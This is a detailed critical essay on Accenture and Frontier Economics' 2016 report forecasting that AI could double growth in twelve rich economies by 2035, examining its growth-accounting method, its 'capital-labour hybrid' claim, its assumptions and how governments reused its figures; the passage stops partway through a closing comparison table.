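# Accenture and Frontier Economics' 2016 report "Why Artificial Intelligence Is the Future of Growth"

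## The report and the growth slowdown it addressed

*Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, by Mark Purdy and Paul Daugherty, is a 27-page report on what artificial intelligence (AI) might do for the economies of rich countries. The consulting and technology company Accenture published it on 28 September 2016. Purdy was then managing director for economic research at the Accenture Institute for High Performance, the company's in-house research group, and Daugherty was Accenture's chief technology officer. Frontier Economics, an outside consultancy, advised Accenture and provided "modelling and guidance on measures of output and productivity", according to *The scope and potential economic impact of artificial intelligence*, a short notice on Frontier's website.

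Both headline projections appear in the title of Accenture's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate* (2016). By 2035, AI could double the annual growth rates of twelve developed economies and raise labour productivity (output per worker or per hour worked) by up to 40 percent.

The twelve countries are Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, which together produce more than half of the world's output. Doubling annual growth from 1.5 to 3 percent cuts the time an economy takes to double in size from about 47 years to about 23. The 40 percent figure is the difference between 2035 with AI and 2035 without it, not a growth rate. Accenture rounded it up from 37 percent, the highest value in the report's chart.

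Accenture sells strategy, consulting and technology services, including AI projects. It benefits when executives and ministers expect a lot from AI, so its projections deserve the same scrutiny as any seller's forecast.

In June 2017 Accenture, again with Frontier's help, followed up with a study of 16 industries in 12 economies, which it announced in *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Increase Corporate Profitability in 16 Industries* (2017). The study projected an extra US$14 trillion of output, and profitability 38 percent higher on average by 2035 for businesses that apply AI successfully.

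### Growth accounting

The report's argument relies on growth accounting, a method economists use to divide an economy's growth among its sources. Robert Solow set it out in 1957.

Accenture measures output as gross value added (GVA), the value of what an economy produces minus the inputs used up in producing it. If a bakery sells bread for £100 and spends £40 on flour and electricity, its GVA is £60. The combined GVA of every business and public service in a country is close to its gross domestic product (GDP), which differs only in how it treats taxes and subsidies on products.

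Two basic inputs, or factors of production, go into that output. Capital is the stock of machines, buildings, software and the like. Labour is the number of people at work, or better, the hours they put in. Output can also grow when neither of them does, because people find better ways of using what they have. Economists call this last part total factor productivity (TFP). The whole account fits on one line:

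g(Y) = a·g(K) + (1 − a)·g(L) + g(TFP)

Here g means "the growth rate of", Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The weight a is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, usually about one third, and workers receive the rest, 1 − a. Income shares serve as weights because, in a competitive market, each unit of capital or labour earns roughly what one more unit would add to output.

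Suppose capital grows 2 percent in a year, labour 0.5 percent and TFP 1 percent. Capital contributes a third of 2, or 0.67 points. Labour contributes two thirds of 0.5, or 0.33 points. With the 1 point from TFP, output grows 2 percent.

Statisticians can't observe total factor productivity directly, so they estimate it by subtracting the measured contributions of capital and labour from output growth. The remainder includes the effects of new technology, as well as better management, changes in regulation and measurement error.

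The same equation gives labour productivity growth. In the example, output grows 2 percent and labour 0.5 percent, so output per worker grows 1.5 percent. TFP growth accounts for one percentage point of that, and the other half point comes from each worker having more capital.

### The slowdown as it looked in 2016

Purdy and Daugherty open with discouraging evidence about every term in the growth equation. Growth in six large economies (Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Germany) averaged 3.0 percent a year in the 1980s, 2.1 percent in the 1990s, and 1.1 percent in both the 2000s and the 2010s. The slowdown is real, but their chart does not fully support their claim that growth rates have been shrinking "across the globe" for three decades. It covers only six rich countries, and the decline it shows stops after the 2000s, a decade whose average includes the financial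 crisis.

The report's TFP figures come from the Conference Board, a business research organisation, and cover the same six countries from 1990 to 2014. TFP growth weakened over that period, mostly in the last ten years.

The report's evidence on capital is a measure called marginal capital efficiency, which fell over fifty years in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. This decline largely repeats the one in the report's GDP chart, because such measures usually divide the year's rise in output by the year's investment. If a country steadily invests a fifth of its output and its growth falls from 3 percent to 1.1 percent, the ratio drops from 15 percent to 5.5 percent even if nothing about its machines has changed.

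The case is strongest on labour, because most of the people who will be working in fifteen years have already been born. Across the twelve countries, recorded growth in the working-age population for 2000–2015 and projected growth for 2016–2030 range from 0.9 percent to about −0.7 percent a year. In the worked example, a fall in labour growth from 0.5 to −0.5 percent would by itself cut output growth from 2 to 1.3 percent.

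Purdy and Daugherty name one pessimist, Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University whose book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* had come out earlier in 2016. In an article for the International Monetary Fund (2016), Gordon called the hundred years after 1870 a "special century", driven by technological changes that "may never be rivaled" in their effect on growth and well-being. He meant electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, the telephone, antibiotics and their offshoots. Much of his argument is that some of these changes can happen only once. For example, a country moves from the farm to the city once, and travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a Boeing 707 but has not become faster since.

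Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, set out the American record, measured between years with similar unemployment so that booms and recessions do not distort it:

| United States, growth in percent a year | 1920–1970 | 1970–2006 | 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3.71 | 3.17 | 1.35 |
| Output per hour | 2.82 | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| Hours worked | 0.89 | 1.42 | 0.38 |

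Gordon had published his forecast before the book, in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014). He expected labour productivity to grow 1.3 percent a year over the 25 to 40 years after 2007, almost exactly its pace between 2004 and 2013. He expected output per person to grow only 0.9 percent a year, because an ageing population works fewer hours. He named three other "headwinds" besides demography: stagnating education, rising inequality and government debt.

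Purdy and Daugherty report Gordon's forecast accurately, along with three of his four headwinds, but they leave out debt. Their examples of his "Great Inventions", spread over two centuries, are the steamship and the telegraph, whereas Gordon assigns the steamship to an earlier industrial revolution and builds his case on the inventions of the late nineteenth century. They also say he predicts a "deficit of innovation", but he assumes that innovation will continue at the pace of the past four decades. He says his forecast requires no further slowdown, since the slowdown already happened around 1972.

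To refute Gordon, an optimist therefore has to show that AI will do more for productivity growth than the computer and the internet did, not just that it is impressive. Those technologies were impressive too, and by his account they gave the United States about a decade of faster productivity growth, from 1996 to 2004 or 2006 depending on the paper.

In the table, output growth falls by 1.82 percentage points after 2006, and slower growth in hours worked accounts for 1.04 of those points. A technology that only made each hour more productive would therefore address the smaller part of the slowdown. This is the appeal of the report's central idea, that AI is a hybrid of capital and labour and can add to the workforce as well as improve it.

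Gordon combined his forecast with official population projections and estimated that potential US output would grow by 1.50 to 1.55 percent a year. Purdy and Daugherty draw on his pessimism in their opening pages, but their baseline scenario for 2035, which excludes any effect of AI, has the United States growing at 2.6 percent, more than a percentage point faster. The higher baseline does not obviously favor their result, since a lower growth rate would have been easier to double. But it does mean that the future they model does not match the slowdown they describe.

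By 2018 Gordon had considered AI directly and expected it to replace jobs in a "steady, evolutionary way". He was thinking of telephone voice recognition, Amazon's book recommendations, legal search and early radiology software, so this part of his argument is more dated than his history. He also disputed the estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, that 47 percent of American jobs would disappear within about 20 years. Accenture's model draws on the same research. His first objection, that the United States had added 10.1 million jobs in the four years since the estimate, is weak, because total employment can rise while machines take over particular jobs. Frey and Osborne's individual predictions are harder to defend. They predicted that 92 percent of retail sales jobs would disappear by 2033, but in early 2017 online shopping still made up 8.5 percent of retail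 trade.

### How governments used the figures

Plenty of consultancies publish forecasts about AI. This one became known partly because governments picked it up, starting with the British one.

For the United Kingdom, Purdy and Daugherty projected an additional US$814 billion of GVA in 2035. Five months later, ministers announced a major review of the country's AI industry in a press release of 26 February 2017, *£17 million boost for the UK's booming artificial intelligence sector*. They credited Accenture and converted the figure to £654 billion, so the estimate was part of the reason for the review from the start.

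Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of the AI company BenevolentTech, led the work. Their report, *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK* (2017), made recommendations on skills, data, research and AI adoption. The government published it on its website on 15 October. According to the accompanying government press release, *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), the country could "unlock £630 billion for the UK economy".

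The second release does not name Accenture, but its figure almost certainly came from Accenture's estimate. US$814 billion is about £654 billion at $1.24 to the pound and £630 billion at $1.29, and the pound rose against the dollar during 2017. The £24 billion difference between the February and October figures appears to be due only to the exchange rate.

The description of the figure changed along with the currency as it was repeated. The original figure is the difference AI makes to the whole economy's output in a single year, 2035. In February ministers wrote of a gain "by 2035", which a reader could easily mistake for a cumulative total. Their subheading described AI as "a sector which could add" the money, as if AI companies themselves would earn it. The October version also left out the date.

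The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018) presented a package of up to £0.95 billion from government, industry and universities, and described it as delivering on the recommendations of Hall and Pesenti's review. Accenture's forecast helped to make the case that AI was worth ministers' attention, but it should not be credited with the funding, since Hall and Pesenti recommended what to do.

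*Economic impacts of artificial intelligence (AI)* (Szczepański, 2019), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, overstated the growth claim. Its list of forecasts begins with Accenture's and includes others from PwC and McKinsey. Szczepański writes that Accenture's research covers 12 developed economies and forecasts that AI could "double annual global economic growth rates" by 2035. He added the word "global"; Purdy and Daugherty claimed a doubling "across these countries" and modelled no others. In its own notice, Frontier Economics also referred to an impact on "the world economy", but it limited the doubling to "adopting countries".

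Doubling growth in the twelve economies Accenture studied would fall well short of doubling world growth. If the rich half of the world economy grows 1.5 percent a year and the other half 4.5 percent, the whole grows 3 percent. Doubling growth in only the rich half would raise world growth to 3.75 percent, a gain of a quarter. For world growth to double, AI would also have to double growth in China, India and the other countries Accenture did not study.

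Szczepański also gives the twelve countries' share of world output as "more than 0.5 %", but the figure in the report is more than 50 percent. Read literally, the sentence means that countries producing about a two-hundredth of the world's output would double global growth. Someone probably converted 50 percent to the fraction 0.5 and then put the percent sign back.

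## The claim that AI is a new factor of production

Economists have always credited the gains from new technology to total factor productivity (TFP). Purdy and Daugherty think this was right for electricity, railways and computers, because those inventions made existing workers and machines far more productive but did not "create entirely new workforces".

AI, they argue, does. It can do things that people do, much faster and on a much greater scale. Their example is legal review, where virtual assistants get through 1,000 documents in days and three people would need six months. (At that pace each person reads fewer than three documents per working day, so either the documents are very long or the comparison flatters the software.)

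AI can also be capital, in the form of robots and other intelligent machines. Unlike ordinary machines, which wear out, AI can learn from its work and get better. Since it works like labour and a company can own it like capital, Purdy and Daugherty call it a "capital-labor hybrid". They add it to the growth equation as a fourth term, beside capital, labour and TFP.

They expect it to raise growth through three channels:

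- **Intelligent automation** means that AI does work that people did. A bank used Amelia, a program from the company IPsoft, to answer mortgage brokers' questions, and it had learned the answers to the 120 most common ones. When Amelia can't answer a question, it passes it to a human colleague and learns from what that person does.
- **Augmentation** means that AI makes existing workers and capital more productive. The robot maker Fanuc built a system called FIELD with Cisco and other firms. It analyses data from factory machines to reduce downtime, which costs one large carmaker an estimated US$20,000 a minute.
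- **Innovation diffusion** means that AI leads to new products and industries. If cars drive themselves, insurers could sell policies that cover all of a customer's travel, and local authorities could charge for roads by use.

### Three scenarios for the United States

To show why the new category matters, Purdy and Daugherty compare three versions of the US economy in 2035:

| Scenario | US GVA in 2035 (US$ billion) | Gain over no AI (US$ billion) | Gain in percent |
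|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23,835 | – | – |
| AI raises only TFP | 24,732 | 897 | 3.8 |
| AI is a new factor of production | 32,140 | 8,305 | 34.8 |

Treating AI as a factor adds US$7,408 billion to the middle scenario, which is 89 percent of the whole gain.

But classifying AI as a new factor of production doesn't itself raise output. If AI does the work of ten million people, the country produces the same amount of goods and services whether statisticians record the AI as capital, labour or something new. In the report's breakdown of the US gain, the extra US$7,408 billion is exactly the sum of intelligent automation (US$4,036 billion) and augmentation (US$3,372 billion). The middle scenario is small because it leaves out both channels and keeps only innovation diffusion.

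The chart compares a small amount of AI with a large amount, and attributes the small amount to "the traditional view". An economist with traditional views who expected AI to take over that much work would also predict a large gain, and would record it under capital and total factor productivity (TFP).

Excluding augmentation from TFP is odd in any case, because the report's own chart describes TFP as a measure of "how well an economy uses its existing capital and people". Getting more output from machines that a factory already owns, as FIELD does, fits that description. If augmentation counts as TFP, the new workforce accounts for at most US$4,036 billion, or just under half of the gain.

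The estimates also give innovation a smaller role than the report's text suggests. Purdy and Daugherty call innovation one of the least-discussed benefits of AI, and they quote David Autor, an MIT economist, as saying that people think too much about AI replacing humans when huge value will come from new goods and services. Yet innovation accounts for only US$897 billion, or 11 percent, of the US gain. Perhaps the model misses most of what Autor had in mind, since products that nobody has invented yet are very hard to value.

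### Machines before AI

The claim that earlier technologies created no workforce is doubtful. If software that answers brokers' questions counts as a virtual workforce, then a combine harvester that replaces dozens of farmhands also counts as a workforce. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), treat AI as the latest form of automation that has continued for at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny through the steam engine and electricity to computer chips.

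Economists did not need a new factor of production for the harvester, and they already count robots and software as capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does the same with computers and publishes data on the income they generate. Company accounts are less complete. Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025) point out in *Evolving the Productivity Equation* that accounting standards keep most AI systems that firms build for themselves off the balance sheet, so firms record them as expenses. Accountants could close this gap by recording the systems as capital.

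The contrast between AI that learns and machines that wear out holds for a single machine. But firms replace old machines with better ones, so capital as a whole was improving long before AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that machines in the United States have been getting better at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

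The exact figure depends heavily on the rate of automation, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over and when. If they halve that rate, the gap for private business since 1950 shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. But whatever the right estimate is, computers clearly improved enormously without learning anything from their users.

AI can also lose value quickly. Farach and colleagues agree with Purdy and Daugherty that AI improves with use, but add that its data becomes outdated and that a better algorithm can make a recent system obsolete almost overnight.

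### Doubling growth with only capital and labour

Aghion and colleagues begin with a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Production consists of many tasks. People do some of them, and once someone has automated a task, capital does it instead. If a is the automated share of tasks, output is:

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

A is the level of TFP. In the long run, if a country invests a steady share of its output, capital per worker grows as fast as output per worker. Call that rate g. Output per worker then grows by g(A) from better technology, plus a·g from the growing stock of capital, so g = g(A) + a·g. Solving for g gives:

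g = g(A) / (1 − a)

If total factor productivity grows 1 percent a year, output per worker grows 1.5 percent a year when a third of tasks are automated and 3 percent when two thirds are. The additional automation doubles growth, even though capital and labour are still the only factors of production in the equation.

This happens because a country can turn its output into more capital but not into more workers. The more tasks capital performs, the more each year's growth contributes to the next year's growth.

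The formula is a poor forecast, however. In this model a is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, so workers' share would fall from two thirds to one third. Aghion and colleagues also note that two centuries of automation should have raised both growth and capital's share of income, but both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. One explanation, which they take from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks as fast as they automate old ones.

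### Labour that can be manufactured

Purdy and Daugherty could reply that the name hardly matters. They could argue that labour has always been the input nobody could manufacture, and that if AI changes this, it removes one of the main limits on growth. "New factor of production" would then be a reasonable way to explain the change to executives.

This is a good reply, and economists who study extreme outcomes from AI reason in much the same way. They just don't need a third factor to do it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in 2025, ask when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. In their simplest case machines can do everything people can:

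Y = A·K + B·L

Here A is how many machines one machine can build in a year, and B is the productivity of a worker. Output grows exponentially even if A never changes, because machines build more machines, and growth speeds up if A rises.

They also consider a case in which land limits production and earns 5 percent of income. Full automation then raises capital's share from 33 to 95 percent, and long-run growth rises more than tenfold. Zeira's formula gives the same answer, since 1 percent divided by 0.05 is 20 percent a year.

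Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, give AI its own term, "artificial labour", alongside capital and human labour. They describe it as working like labour in production and accumulating like capital, which is very close to Purdy and Daugherty's hybrid.

Workers' savings finance part of the investment in automation, and automation may shrink the wages those savings come from. Edhan and Hellman treat artificial labour separately because they want to know when automation can pay for itself, so they need to track the income that artificial labour earns for its owners. They find that more artificial labour always increases the savings available from sources other than workers. It lowers workers' total income if it is a close substitute for them and raises it if it is a weak one. Their work is theoretical and doesn't estimate how fast any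 country will grow, so it supports Accenture's concept but not its numbers.

Farach and colleagues make the broader case for a factor they call "digital labor". Unlike a worker or a lathe, a trained model can be copied at almost no cost and used by many people at once. They compare their proposal to human capital. Economists at first resisted counting education and skills as capital, but by 1992 a standard growth model included them.

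Their main complaint is that the gains from AI are currently hidden in total factor productivity (TFP). If they are right, Purdy and Daugherty's middle scenario makes no sense, because TFP would then include much of AI's contribution, not just US$897 billion.

Other papers from 2026 model AI differently, and there is still no agreed place for it in the growth equation ten years after Accenture's report. *AI and the Economy* (2026) treats AI as a new form of capital that also raises TFP. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) divides capital into a physical stock and an AI stock, each with its own depreciation rate. *Forecasting AI-Era Productivity* (2026) argues that AI is not an independent input because its effect depends on the people who use it.

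### Weak links

A more serious objection applies whatever economists call AI. In Zeira's formula, enough output from automated tasks can make up for a shortage of everything else, but in real production it often can't. For example, a hospital with instant, perfect diagnoses still needs people to lift and wash patients.

Aghion and colleagues therefore prefer a model in which tasks are "weak links", so the scarcest ones limit total output. They build on William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones expand. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, until almost none are left. Growth stays steady, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because their few remaining tasks are essential and expensive.

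Jones and Tonetti calculate how much this could matter. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3.

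Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. One estimate puts all cognitive work at about a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 19 percent (the published figure is 18).

Accenture projects a gain of 35 percent for the United States, nearly twice the calculated gain, from AI that is far from infinitely productive. This doesn't refute the projection, because the calculation leaves out what displaced office workers could do elsewhere and what the country could build by investing the extra income. The calculation is also very sensitive to σ, and the gain is 50 percent when σ is 0.5.

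There is some evidence for a low value. Computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to about 3.0 percent now, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share should have risen.

Weak links delay fast growth, but they don't necessarily prevent it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) thinks growth may well accelerate, but he expects large gains only once machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back. In his simulations with Tonetti, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth is close to 10 percent by 2040. Accenture's projected doubling of growth rates by 2035 is a much faster rise than in the first simulation, but a slower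 one than in the second.

### Bold for a consultancy

In a footnote to an earlier version of their review, *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), Trammell and Korinek noted that most major consulting firms had published summaries of AI's economic effects, and judged that Accenture's "appears to go furthest in discussing AI's transformative possibilities". They were comparing how ambitious the summaries were and did not assess Accenture's model. They also explained that by "a transformative effect on growth" Purdy and Daugherty meant a doubling of growth.

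Trammell and Korinek consider a much wider range of outcomes. AI might reduce growth, or raise it permanently, as the Industrial Revolution raised world growth from near zero to over 2 percent a year. Growth might also accelerate without limit, or even fast enough to make output infinite in finite time. They regard infinite output as physically impossible, but think an economy could follow a similar path until it ran short of something like land or energy.

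The highest growth rate Accenture projects is 4.6 percent, for the United States in 2035, a rate that Purdy and Daugherty compare to the economic peak of the 1980s. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, include an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows 15 percent a year. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

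## How the model produced its numbers

The published account of Accenture's model is a two-page appendix. In it, Purdy and Daugherty say they began with a growth model by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They don't cite a paper, but they describe labour as "a continuum of tasks" that either people or AI can perform, which matches the model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

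### A border between people and machines

Hanson arranges all jobs along a line from 0 to 1, starting with those in which people have the smallest advantage over computers. Computers do every job below a border on the line, and people do every job above it. As computers get cheaper, the border moves up and people lose the jobs it passes. Everyone further up the line gains, because in this model better work in one job makes the work in every other job more valuable.

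He calculates growth with a simpler version, in which computers stay in a small sector of their own until they become able to do any human job:

g(Y) = (g(A) + α·g(H) − γ·g(P)) / (1 − β − γ)

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, H is the human population and P is the price of computers. The weights α, β and γ measure how much output depends on human labour, ordinary capital and computers. Technology improves 1 percent a year and the population grows 1.5 percent. Computer prices halve every two years, which enters the formula as −34.7 percent a year.

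| | Without machine intelligence | With machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of human labour (α) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight of ordinary capital (β) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight of computers (γ) | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Growth | (1 + 0.375 + 0.69) / 0.48 = 4.3% | (1 + 0 + 9.36) / 0.23 = 45% |

Output doubles every 16 years in the first case and every 18 months in the second. Growth is faster in the second case because falling computer prices count for 27 percent of production instead of 2 percent, and because the denominator shrinks, as it does in Zeira's formula when machines take over more tasks. If people insist on human service in some jobs, so that human labour keeps a weight of 0.05, output still doubles every 27 months.

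Hanson calls his parameters conservative, but his other assumptions are generous. In his model, machines never wear out, and new ones are ready for work immediately. A large enough improvement in some jobs can also make up for slow progress in the rest, so the weak links that worry other economists don't hold growth back.

Wages rise for a long time in this model and then fall. While people still do most jobs, they earn more as the economy grows. Once machines can do nearly everything, workers compete with computers that keep getting cheaper, and wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices, possibly below what a person needs to live on. People could still grow richer if they owned enough of the machines. Wages avoid this fall only if the human advantage in the last few jobs has no upper limit, or if customers will pay extra for work done by a human.

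Accenture's version stops long before that point because it assumes that AI does only half of what it could. It also holds employment constant, and the appendix doesn't mention wages.

### The AI absorption rate

For each country, Accenture estimated an AI absorption rate, the share of workers' tasks that AI takes over. It started with Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), a study of which American occupations computers could take over.

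Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then trained a statistical classifier on nine traits from a US government database, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. The 47 percent estimate that Gordon disputed is the share of American workers in occupations with a probability above 70 percent.

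They tested the classifier by training it on half of their labels and having it predict the other half. It scored 0.894, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score shows that their judgements followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right, because the classifier could only be tested against more of those judgements.

Accenture combined these estimates by country and industry, according to each country's mix of occupations. It then assumed that companies would use 50 percent of AI's technological potential by 2035, a figure it chose from a range of 0 to 100 percent and called "reasonable". The appendix gives no evidence for this figure.

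Much of the gain depends on the assumption of constant long-run employment. Suppose AI takes over a quarter of all work. If the people who did that work stay idle, the country produces what it did before with fewer workers. Output rises only if they do other useful work, and Accenture assumes that, in the long run, they do. In its results for the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, output and output per worker rise by the same percentage, so the scenarios with and without AI must employ the same number of people.

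Finally, Accenture adjusted the rates for national absorptive capacity (NAC), its index of how readily a country turns new technology into growth. The index combines 55 indicators under four pillars and compares each country with the top performer, the United States. The appendix mentions communications infrastructure, reliable regulation and digital investment. Frontier Economics adds a solid research base, flexible organisations and healthy attitudes towards data security and privacy.

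The appendix doesn't say exactly how these steps fit together, but the United States can serve as a rough example. If the 47 percent of jobs at high risk is treated as 47 percent of tasks and then halved for uptake, the absorption rate is 23.5 percent. The index doesn't change that rate because the United States is the benchmark. A country with the same mix of jobs and 70 percent of the American score would have a rate of about 16.5 percent.

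If AI does 23.5 percent of the work for free and everyone it displaces finds equally productive work, the country has the equivalent of 31 percent more labour. Labour has a weight of about two thirds in production, so with the same capital, output rises by about 20 percent. Accenture's figure for intelligent automation in the United States is 17 percent of baseline output. The two percentages are close enough to suggest that Accenture did a similar calculation, although many others would also give 17 percent.

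With Hanson's own parameters, his formula would give growth of about 8 percent a year if machines did 23.5 percent of the jobs in his model and that share then stayed fixed. Accenture's figure for the United States is 4.6 percent, so Accenture must have chosen parameters that produce much slower growth or changed the equation.

### What the index does to the results

Purdy and Daugherty observe that every country with a significant gain from AI ranks high on the index. This isn't evidence that absorptive capacity matters, because they used the index to calculate the gains.

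The index seems to have had a large effect on the ranking. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) describes earlier studies that applied the American automation probabilities to European jobs. Those studies estimated that about 35 percent of jobs were at risk in Finland and 59 percent in Germany, and found the highest exposure in southern Europe. Accenture nevertheless projects a larger percentage gain for Finland than for Germany, and its smallest gains are for Italy and Spain. The index can't explain why Finland gains slightly more than the United States, which has the top score and, on these estimates, a larger share of jobs at risk.

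Accenture and Frontier had already used the index in *The Growth Game-Changer*, a 2015 study of the industrial internet, which connects machines and sensors to networks. That study projected that the industrial internet would raise GDP in 2030 by 1.0 to 1.5 percent. The smallest gain in the AI report, 11 percent, is about seven times the higher figure. Since both studies used the same index, the difference must come mainly from the other assumptions, especially how much work AI takes over.

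### A higher level or faster growth

A technology can raise output once or lastingly raise its growth rate. If a factory installs a robot that makes it 10 percent more productive, its output rises 10 percent and stays there. Growth is faster during the installation and then returns to normal. For growth to stay faster, the robots have to keep improving faster than the old machines did.

The two cases can look identical in 2035 and very different later. The table below is an illustration that extends Accenture's US figures by 20 years:

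| US output (US$ billion) | 2035 | 2055 | Gain over no AI in 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, growth of 2.6% | 23,835 | 39,800 | – |
| One-off gain, then growth of 2.6% | 32,140 | 53,700 | 35% |
| Lasting growth of 4.6% | 32,140 | 79,000 | 98% |

Purdy and Daugherty write as if the higher growth lasts. They promise "high and long-lasting economic growth" and chart how many years each economy would take to double in size. The US economy would have to keep growing at 4.6 percent a year to double in about 15 years.

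Judging by the published figures, Accenture seems to have applied the higher growth rates for about 16 years, from around 2019 to 2035. A US economy growing 4.6 percent a year instead of 2.6 percent would take 15.5 years to get 35 percent ahead. The same calculation gives 15.7 years for Japan and 16.7 for Britain, and rounding in the growth rates could account for the differences. If US growth had instead climbed steadily from 2.6 percent in 2016 to 4.6 percent in 2035, output would be only about 20 percent higher.

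Whether growth stays higher after 2035 depends on how fast Accenture assumed AI would improve, and the appendix doesn't give that rate. In Hanson's model, growth stays higher because computers keep getting cheaper and do a growing share of the work. If AI instead takes over a fixed share of tasks once and then improves no faster than other technology, growth returns to its old rate.

The appendix also contains no equations, no other parameter values and no absorption rate for any country. Accenture gives no range of uncertainty, although it considered uptake from zero to the maximum and could have published results for several values. The appendix also does not explain how Accenture estimated augmentation and innovation diffusion, which together account for 51 percent of the US gain.

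Small changes to a model like this can greatly alter its results. In one variation, Hanson lets technology improve with production experience. Lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth becomes impossible.

Accenture could have published more about its model. PwC, another large consultancy, issued a separate technical report, *Macroeconomic impact of AI* (2018), for its own AI forecast. Academic economists have also modeled augmentation explicitly. Lennox and Dixon's *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (2026) models the Australian economy using a continuum of tasks, each of which can be done by a person alone, by a person with AI, or automatically.

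### Jobs, tasks and what machines can do

According to the appendix, Frey and Osborne took a "task-based approach". They considered tasks when labelling occupations but gave each occupation a single probability, as if everyone in it did the same work.

Arntz and colleagues used a survey of what individual workers do. They found that people in the same occupation had quite different duties, and that many in supposedly high-risk occupations also did things that are hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face. They estimated that only 9 percent of jobs were automatable, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. Their paper came out in June 2016, three months before Accenture's report, which doesn't cite it. A later study of 32 countries, which Deranty and Corbin (2022) discuss in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, produced an estimate in between. In that study,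 Nedelkoska and Quintini rated 14 percent of jobs as highly automatable and another 32 percent as having a risk of 50 to 70 percent.

Accenture would have been wrong to put 9 percent straight into its model, though, because the model needed the share of tasks AI can do, and the 9 percent figure measures the share of jobs. A job in which AI can do half the tasks may not count as automatable, but those tasks still belong in an absorption rate. The 47 percent figure also measures jobs, but it errs in the other direction by counting whole jobs as automatable when parts of them aren't.

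Some of the 2013 predictions about technology have held up better than others. Frey and Osborne thought computers were unlikely to replace people in creative and socially demanding work within a decade or two. They noted that chat programs still couldn't convince the judges of an annual contest that they were human, and that a computer would struggle to make a subtle joke. Language models now converse fluently and produce all kinds of creative writing. But Frey and Osborne also suggested that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable", which seems much more plausible today than it probably did to many readers then.

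Accenture has raised its estimate of the share of British working hours that AI could "enable" from 47 to 82 percent, according to *Harnessing frontier AI capabilities to unlock frontline productivity and growth* (2026), a summary of new Accenture research by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The 47 percent figure matches Frey and Osborne's only by coincidence. Enabling an hour of work is a looser standard than taking it over, but if 82 percent were the technological potential, an uptake of just 29 percent would produce the same absorption rate as in the illustration above.

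The 2016 report may have underestimated what AI would be able to do but overestimated how much of it companies would use. The new research describes "uneven organisational progress" and largely uncaptured gains. Accenture's 2026 report on Britain, *Generating impact*, says that AI capability is advancing faster than its economic impact.

Adoption surveys can't easily test the 50 percent assumption. A survey of how many companies use AI counts a company the same way whether AI does 1 percent of its work or half. The model uses the share of suitable work that AI does, which is much harder to measure.

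### Acemoglu's smaller gain

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated a far smaller gain in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024). His method also starts with the share of tasks that AI could affect, but it then accounts for how much AI improves those tasks.

BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* builds on his approach to model the British economy from 2026 to 2036. For each industry, BCG multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI by the change in the share of firms that adopt it and by the resulting improvement in workers' productivity. This gives a rise in TFP, which BCG converts into labour productivity and GDP.

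Accenture has rough equivalents for exposure and adoption, but it publishes nothing for the improvement in productivity. The following illustration shows how much that matters. It puts Accenture's inputs into a chain like BCG's, lets capital grow in line with output, and then lowers the inputs one at a time:

| Work AI could do | Uptake | Productivity gain in that work | Gain in output per worker |
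|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 50% | 94% | 35% |
| 47% | 50% | 25% | 9% |
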